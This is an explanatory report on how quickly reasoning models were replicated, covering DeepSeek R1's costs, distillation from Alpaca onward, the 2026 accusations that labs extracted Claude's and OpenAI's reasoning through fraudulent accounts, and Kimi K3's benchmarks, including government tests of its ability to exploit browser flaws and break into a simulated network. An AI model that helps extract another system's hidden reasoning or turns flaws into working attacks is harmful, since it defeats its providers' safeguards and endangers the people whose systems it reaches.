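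DeepSeek reports that the reasoning training took 101,000 processor-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for generating the examples and 41,000 for R1. At the same price, this training cost $294,000 in total, about 5% of the cost of the base model.

| | Cost at $2 per processor-hour |
|---|---|
| V3, final run | about $5.6 million |
| R1-Zero | $202,000 |
| Generating examples | $10,000 |
| R1 | $82,000 |
| Total for the final runs | about $5.9 million |

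These costs exclude salaries, the abandoned experiments with search and step-by-step rewards, and the trials on smaller models. DeepSeek gives no total. If all its computing cost about four times as much as the final runs, as in Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, DeepSeek would have spent more than $20 million. The hardware was a bigger expense. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) gives a figure of 10,000 NVIDIA processors, but V3's two-month run would have used only about 2,000. Renting 10,000 for a year at DeepSeek's price would cost $175 million. The $5.9 million is a fair estimate of what a competent team with a working recipe would pay to repeat the final runs, but it leaves out the cost of finding the recipe.

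### Rebuilding R1

DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, with code for running it, but did not release the training data or the training code. Its first paper left out most of the training settings, such as the learning rates. A revised version included many of these and described the data by subject and size. It also states that the data is public, but has "xxx" in place of the web address.

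Within days, Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to build the missing parts in public, according to Fortune (2025). The project's page, *Open R1*, lists three steps: reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then carry out the whole sequence from base model to finished product. Hugging Face completed the first step in May 2025 with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 350,000 solutions written by R1. When Hugging Face tested this model against DeepSeek's, its own scored higher on AIME 2024 (52.7% to 51.3%) but lower on MATH-500 (89.0% to 93.5%). As of spring 2026, the page did not mark the other two steps as complete, and Hugging Face had not changed the code since about September 2025.

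Even checking DeepSeek's scores was difficult. In its first paper, DeepSeek reported averages over 4 to 64 attempts per question without specifying the number for each test. Hugging Face used 64 for the AIME and measured 63.0% for the largest of the small models, compared with DeepSeek's reported 70.0%. Hugging Face attributed the gap to the number of attempts, but DeepSeek also used 64, according to its revised paper. With that many attempts at 30 problems, chance should rarely move the average by more than two or three points, so some other detail of the testing probably caused the gap.

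Other groups tried the reinforcement learning on a smaller scale. TinyZero reproduced the "aha" behaviour for under $30 on a model with 3 billion parameters, and a group at Fudan University did so with about 300 lines of core code, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 27 hours on eight processors. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, or 43.3%, close to the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. One more or fewer correct answer would change the score by about three points.

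| Starting model | Trained by | Method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base (671 billion) | DeepSeek (R1-Zero) | Reinforcement learning | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 43.3 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Light-R1 project | Fine-tuning on R1's solutions | 73.0 |
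| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hugging Face | Fine-tuning on R1's solutions | 52.7 |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first two rows are the best evidence that the starting model matters. The same company applied much the same method to both models, for more than 10,000 steps each, and the results differ by 31 points. DeepSeek's earliest trials, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no useful improvement. Size is only part of the explanation, since Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, which were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, did improve.

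The best reproductions trained on R1's published solutions instead of repeating R1's training, so the missing data was much less of an obstacle. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nine collections of such solutions, ranging from 817 examples to 1.4 million. Only two of the projects explicitly reported removing popular test questions from their data, and one, Light-R1, found questions from MATH-500 in several of the others' collections. Some of the reported scores may therefore be too high.

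### How much the reinforcement learning added

Liu and colleagues doubted that the Qwen models were a fair test of R1-Zero's method. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when they gave it the bare question. When they wrapped the question in DeepSeek's instruction about reasoning and answers, it solved none. A team that started from DeepSeek's instruction would see accuracy climb from zero, but part of the training would only undo the damage done by the instruction. Liu and colleagues suspected that Alibaba had pretrained the model on questions joined to their answers, which would have already partly trained it to solve problems.

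They also ran V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was actually trained from, on 500 mathematics questions. V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with more self-checking were not necessarily more accurate.

Part of the growth in length may be a side effect of the algorithm. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000 tokens, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and wrong answers stopped getting longer while accuracy held up. The formula in DeepSeek's R1 paper doesn't include the division by length, so it is uncertain how much this affected R1-Zero.

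Later research asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Researchers test this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential study that compared base and trained models on both one attempt and many. Standard training often raised accuracy on the first attempt, but with many attempts the trained model solved no more problems than its base model, and sometimes fewer. This may be because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

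There is also evidence for the opposite view. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn simple steps it sometimes gets right and combine them into solutions that its base model never produced. It cites experiments on artificial puzzles in which success over many attempts rose substantially. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts the limit for standard training but argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems can overcome it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated, and cites a finding that starting a Qwen base model's answer with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from training.

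Both sides may be right about different problems, since artificial puzzles break into simple steps more neatly than competition mathematics does. For replication, it matters more that R1-Zero gave the right answer on the first try five times as often as its base model, because that is what users want. But if most of the ability was already in V3-Base, then the secret part of o1 was a cheap procedure applied to an expensive model, and any company with a strong base model already had most of what it needed to replicate o1.

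### How long the method stayed secret

R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the same lag from test scores. The first full-size copy of GPT-3 had taken nearly two years, so secrecy about o1 delayed replication less than the cost of hardware had for GPT-3.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 had also given competitors the most useful information, that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept improving with more compute. This probably spared them a great deal of doubt. DeepSeek may not have needed the announcement. Its paper mentions a trial of the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, "prior to the launch" of o1, though this may mean only that the Qwen model was older than o1. If the trial itself came first, DeepSeek discovered the method independently, and OpenAI could not have prevented that by keeping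 its own work secret.

Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, went further in *We Have No Moat* (Zemlin, 2025). He wrote that proprietary developers' lead had shrunk to 24 hours, because Hugging Face had published an imitation of OpenAI's research assistant a day after its launch. He conceded that the imitation was not yet comparable. It was also software built around existing models, which is much easier to copy than a training method. The evidence from o1 suggests that a training method takes a few months to copy, provided that competitors know it exists and already have a base model good enough to use it on.

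Replicating R1 itself has taken longer. More than a year after R1's release, the Open-R1 project had not reproduced the full training, even with the weights and a detailed paper to work from. Few people had a strong reason to finish the work, since anyone could download the model.

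## Training on a proprietary model's outputs: from Alpaca to the 2026 dispute

The groups that came closest to R1 did so by training smaller models on its answers. This shortcut, called distillation, doesn't require knowing how the original developer built its model. The builder sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, saves the answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, to give similar ones. In classic distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a proprietary model usually receive only the text, so they have to train the student on that alone.

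### Alpaca

In March 2023 a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on text generated by text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's commercial models. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) explained that an academic group needed a strong pretrained model and good examples of how to follow instructions. Meta had just supplied the pretrained model, and text-davinci-003 could generate the examples.

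To make Alpaca, Stanford researchers began with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003 as examples and asked it for more, until they had 52,000 different instructions with answers. This cost less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. At the speed Meta reached when training OPT, eight processors would perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, pretraining the LLaMA model had taken about 4.2 × 10²² operations, so fine-tuning added roughly 0.03% to the compute Meta had used.

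Five of the student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. With 179 judgements, chance could move either count by about 13, so the result shows only that neither model was far ahead on these requests. The requests were for writing such as emails and social media posts, which depends more on fluency than on knowledge. Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than OpenAI's model. It also named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. The group later took down its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

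OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Partly for that reason, Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research, though they published the examples and the training recipe.

### The "no moat" memo and Sutskever's answer

Other groups followed within weeks. Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, cost about $300 to train, and Koala, from Berkeley, cost about $100. In early April Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) later named Sernau as its author.

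Sernau thought that cheap fine-tuning had changed the economics, and he gave much of the credit to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For example, if part of a model's weights form a 4,096 × 4,096 table, LoRA leaves the table unchanged and learns a correction to it, stored as the product of a 4,096 × 8 table and an 8 × 4,096 table. The developer then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People can share these corrections and add new ones on top, whereas a company that trains a new model from scratch discards earlier improvements.

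Sernau wrote in the memo that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He expected customers to stop paying for a restricted model once a free one was about as good. He also thought secrecy was futile while researchers kept moving between companies, and he wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they asked.

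Sernau's evidence that the free models were nearly as good came largely from people's impressions. Users preferred Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, slightly more than half the time. Vicuna's developers had GPT-4 grade its answers, a method he called suspect.

In June, at Tel Aviv University, a researcher asked OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, whether open models could match GPT-4 without new technical advances. Sutskever replied that someone might reproduce GPT-4 one day, but companies would have a much more powerful model by then, so there would "always be a gap", perhaps a growing one, according to Communications of the ACM's *Can Artificial Intelligence be Open Sourced?*. Analytics India Magazine's *When Sam Altman was Stumped* reports that he also said each new model took more engineering and research, so open models would come more from large firms than from small groups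 of researchers.

Sutskever was right about who would build the open models, since Meta matched GPT-4 and DeepSeek matched o1. He was less right that the gap would grow, at least when measured in time, because o1's lead was much shorter than GPT-3's. Sernau's claim that inexpensive fine-tuning had almost closed the gap was easier to test, and a group at Berkeley had already tested it.

### What the imitations had learned

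In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, several of whom had built Koala, published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained three base models to imitate ChatGPT: the largest GPT-2 and the LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text from 300,000 to 150 million tokens.

Most of their data was meant to teach the student models ChatGPT's general behaviour. It consisted of about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. They also made a narrow set of 6,000 questions and answers by having ChatGPT write examples in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

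About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

However, training on the general conversations did not improve the students' scores on MMLU, Natural Questions or a programming test, and sometimes lowered them. Adding more conversations did not help, but starting from a larger base model did. ChatGPT answered 31% of the Natural Questions correctly, and the students scored as follows.

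| Imitation data | LLaMA-7B (% correct) | LLaMA-13B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The narrow data closed seven of the 11 points between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT. The general conversations widened the gap by five.

Gudibande and colleagues attributed the crowd workers' enthusiasm largely to style, which they measured. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, while an imitation model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list 83% of the time. Asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list and a summary, like ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant training could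 easily miss the error. The researchers also left programming requests out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, which removed one of the tasks on which imitation had failed.

LLaMA was pretrained on nearly 7,000 times as many tokens as the largest imitation set contained. Gudibande and colleagues therefore saw fine-tuning as a way to draw out knowledge a model already has. They warned that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. They recommended building better base models, but also concluded that a group whose base model was already as good as a competitor's could easily copy how the competitor's model responds.

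This was strong evidence against Sernau's claim about quality, but it covered only small models and simple copying. Gudibande and colleagues noted that a builder might get more from a teacher model by choosing the questions cleverly, or by having it score the student's answers during reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning traces as training data

R1 gave distillers a different kind of text, because its answers include the reasoning, often thousands of tokens of it. DeepSeek used these answers to fine-tune several small models, which it released alongside R1. *AraReasoner* (2025) lists four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the small models outperformed their original developers' instruction-tuned versions. The largest Qwen-based model reportedly beat o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, on several benchmarks.

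This time the improvement appeared in tests with checkable answers. Hugging Face's small student model solved more than half of the 2024 AIME, while Anthropic's proprietary Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.0% in DeepSeek's tests. For models with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning on R1's solutions had also worked far better than reinforcement learning.

The target was narrower than in the Berkeley study, since mathematics and programming are closer to the 6,000 factual questions than to ChatGPT's whole range of behaviour. Written solutions also contain procedures that a student model can apply to problems it has never seen. It can reuse the habit of checking a result, for example, whereas learning the capital of Tanzania gives it only one fact. Software can check many of the final answers, so developers can discard wrong solutions before training.

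The base models had improved too. Alibaba had pretrained its Qwen models on a great deal of mathematics, and DeepSeek thinks its own base model's pretraining data included a large amount of reasoning. No experiment described here separates these causes. The later results are still compatible with the 2023 conclusion that pretraining supplies most of the ability, because a student model built on Qwen started with far more mathematical knowledge than one built on LLaMA.

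A developer can also distil a competitor's model without meaning to. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which V3-Base may have learned from. DeepSeek adds that it did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of pretraining. These statements don't cover the data it later used to train V3 to follow instructions.

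### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI first raised the issue after R1's release, saying it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). That same month, Google reported an incident involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

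Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests were for | Evidence linking them to the company |
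|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

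Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetition. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers, and a developer could use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which Gudibande and colleagues had not tested. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. In some cases other companies had noticed the same activity on their own systems.

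If the description is accurate, it is good evidence that the three companies collected Claude's answers for training, but Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to trust its account. How much the answers helped is harder to judge. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and its total was less than half the number of R1 solutions Hugging Face used to train its small student model. But even a small number of examples can have an effect, since Alpaca changed LLaMA's behaviour with 52,000.

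Anthropic went further, claiming that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but its figures do not establish this. To test the claim, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and Anthropic reported no such comparison. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it used the accusation to defend limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which it had long supported.

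Liu asked the three companies for comment, and TechInformed reported that none had responded publicly when it published its article. Public replies came later, after the American government took up the accusation. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build its new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days since Claude Fable 5 became public. The short interval is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's output. It doesn't rule out fine-tuning on Claude's answers, which can take hours or days, and Moonshot could have collected answers from earlier Claude models for much longer.

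On 27 July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked any evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

In September three American security agencies said that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The ministry called this groundless and threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li complained in the state-run Global Times that the agencies had provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

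The agencies' figure of ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining text. That much text could improve a model's reasoning or coding but could not replace pretraining, so the accused companies still had to build or obtain strong base models.

OpenAI accused Moonshot again at the end of September. It said it had detected more than 10,000 attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). OpenAI linked a core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group. Moonshot had released K3 about a week before the peak, so answers collected during the peak cannot have been used to train the version it first released.

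### Permission and property

The dispute is about distilling a model without its owner's permission, and nobody in it objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The three American agencies also recognise it as legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

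Kratsios described Moonshot's alleged conduct as stealing American technology. Shen reports that several AI experts replied that a model's output is not under copyright, so distilling it is not theft of intellectual property. Even if they are right about copyright, opening accounts under false pretences and breaking a contract can still be wrong. Anthropic's complaint that its terms of service were violated is therefore easier to defend than the accusation of theft.

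The ministry's charge of a double standard has some basis. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune (2026). But Moonshot had released K2.5 for anyone to download, so the case is quite different from one in which a developer forbids the practice and then discovers it. Stanford's Alpaca is a more awkward precedent, because the Stanford team openly used a paid service whose terms banned using it to build competing models, and relied on their academic purpose to comply with those terms.

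Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues, however, had found that their student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they also learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Both claims can be true if the result depends on what the builder copies. General conversations include refusals, but a collection of coding solutions contains few examples of declining a dangerous request.

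### Whether a student can pass its teacher

There is a mathematical reason to expect a pure imitation to stop at its teacher's level. When a student trains on text the teacher wrote, its average loss is

student's loss = teacher's loss on its own text + D

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities are the same. Training can reduce D but not the first term, so a perfect student is an exact copy, including the mistakes. Gudibande and colleagues accordingly described imitation models as roughly limited by the abilities of their target.

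This limit no longer holds once the builder selects which of the teacher's answers to train on. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time and the builder collects 16 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt will almost always be correct. A student trained only on the correct attempts may learn to solve such problems more often than the teacher does.

DeepSeek did something similar when it trained Dev3, an intermediate version of R1, mostly on correct solutions from its predecessor, Dev2. Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on the AIME and in programming contests (a rating of 1746 versus 1687), but lower on factual recall (24.9% versus 28.2%). The comparison is imperfect because the two models shared a base and DeepSeek also trained Dev3 on examples of other tasks. Still, it suggests that a student can slightly outperform its teacher where software can check the answers.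 Reinforcement learning can improve the student further because the reward then comes from checking its answers, not from the teacher.

In the results given above, none of the student models that outsiders trained on R1's solutions matched R1 on the AIME. In April 2026 Kratsios made a broader claim, writing that distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that abilities built this way might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His first claim is plausible for a company that relies on distillation alone, but weaker for one with a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had.

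Outsiders cannot start distilling a model until its laboratory makes it available, but the delay after that can be short. MiniMax switched to a new teacher model within a day, and Stanford's fine-tuning took an afternoon. For a company that already has a suitable base model, distillation by itself need not take more than a few weeks. A company without one must first pretrain its own or wait for someone else to release one, as Stanford waited for LLaMA.

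## Kimi K3 and the measured lag of open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best proprietary models on sale. Customers could use it from 16 July, and the weights went online on 27 July. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3. Moonshot designed the architecture itself, so K3 replicates the American models only in performance, even if Moonshot trained it partly on Claude's answers, as the American government alleged. How closely it matches them varies from test to test, which is one reason estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

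### How K3 works and what Moonshot published

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's V3. In 92 of its 93 layers, most of the parameters belong to 896 small networks called experts. For each token, another small network, the router, scores all 896. The 16 with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their results, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts. Two further experts process every token.

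The published dimensions show how much arithmetic this saves. Each of the 896 experts consists of three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters in all. The layers together therefore store

92 × 896 × 33 million ≈ 2.72 trillion

parameters in these experts, but for any one token they use only

92 × 16 × 33 million ≈ 49 billion.

Counting the parts of the model that process every token, K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than GPT-3, which used all of its 175 billion parameters. But the computer running K3 needs quick access to all 2.8 trillion parameters, because the next token may go to any of the experts.

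Moonshot published the weights with a 47-page technical report on the architecture, data, training and evaluation. It also released some of its training software, including the program that ran 51 million isolated virtual machines in which the model practised using software, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the technical report, describes how Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples after pre-training, used reinforcement learning to train nine specialists that differed in subject and reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model.

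Moonshot described how it collected K3's training data but did not release the data, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out, so the model is open-weight but not fully open. K3 also has a custom Moonshot licence. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the terms for its successor, K3.1 Pro, require a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out such conditions.

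### Where K3 matched proprietary models

Moonshot AI conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, that K3's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The model card gives the following scores, in per cent.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
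| SWE-Marathon (very long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| MathVision (mathematics problems with pictures) | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a desktop computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
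| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

Moonshot ran some of these tests itself and took other scores from public leaderboards or from its rivals. K3's lead over Fable on SWE-Marathon is poor evidence because Anthropic's service switched from Fable to a fallback, apparently a weaker model, on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable's score.

The evidence on mathematics is limited. MathVision is the only mathematics test on the model card, and all three models score so high on it that the results barely distinguish them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot reported no scores for the AIME, the exam on which DeepSeek had compared R1 with o1, or for HMMT, a similar contest. CritPt is the closest test in the table to research mathematics. On that test, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K3 solved about a quarter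 fewer problems than GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 therefore matched the proprietary models on exam-style problems, but there is no good evidence that it did so on harder ones.

Outside rankings broadly agree with Moonshot's own summary. K3 came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and first in a website-building contest, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Developers vote in that contest without knowing which model wrote the page. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on professional tasks, Fable led K3 by 61 Elo points, which means that graders would prefer Fable's work about 59% of the time. By September, Mozilla put the lead at 92 points, which corresponds to a preference for Fable about 63% of the time.

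### An independent test of hacking

K3 did much worse when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its ability to attack computers before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, each model received 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs from websites and had to turn them into working attacks.

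*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it for any.

In the second test, the models attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable proprietary models finished it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it, so even the successful run shows only that K3 can break into small, weakly protected systems. The testers switched off the American models'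 safeguards, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what customers can get them to do.

K3 still beat the strongest earlier open-weight model for such work, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack. The security company Irregular also found K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 solved challenges in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved none, though it had no confirmed success on a harder set.

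AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before K3's weights, put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind proprietary models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two proprietary models made in April 2026, and three months after that jump, K3 had not done so.

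K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, came much closer. Moonshot reported that it scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, nearly the American average from July, although different testers produced the two figures. The model reached this score after Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from its training. On one of Moonshot's internal tests, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar unfiltered one 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Proprietary models had also improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in Moonshot's table, which appears in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

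### Counting the days

Raschka measures lag by looking backwards from an open-weight model's score. Let s be the score, and T(s) the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high. On day t the lag is

lag = t − T(s)

He takes the scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of fields. It scored 337 on the index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag was still counted from 1 September and had grown to 93 days.

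| Model | Score | Weights released | First proprietary model at that level | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 4 November | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 1 December | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model of this class and was the best from an American company. By this measure, it was about three months behind the best Chinese model.

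The lag would have grown by the same 29 days even if no proprietary developer had released anything since September, so the increase does not mean that K3.1 Pro got worse or that its competitors got better. Without such releases, K3.1 Pro would have been level with the frontier but still measured as 93 days behind it. In fact the frontier had moved, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with a score of 368, which no open-weight model had reached. The lag in days should therefore be reported with the gap in points.

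Measuring the lag only on release days gives a lower figure than averaging it over time, because the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears and then drops. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model improved on K3 in between, the lag rose from 95 to 195 days before falling to 64, and averaged 145 days, or nearly five months, over that period.

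The lag also depends on which release date is used. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, 12 days before anyone could download the weights. Counted from 23 October, the lag is 52 days, which is the better figure for customers who only want a cheaper service. Anyone who needs to alter the model or run it themselves had to wait for the weights.

### Why other estimates differ

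The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed proprietary ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. The gap in index points hardly differed, at eight in the newer estimate and seven in the earlier one, so the change is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

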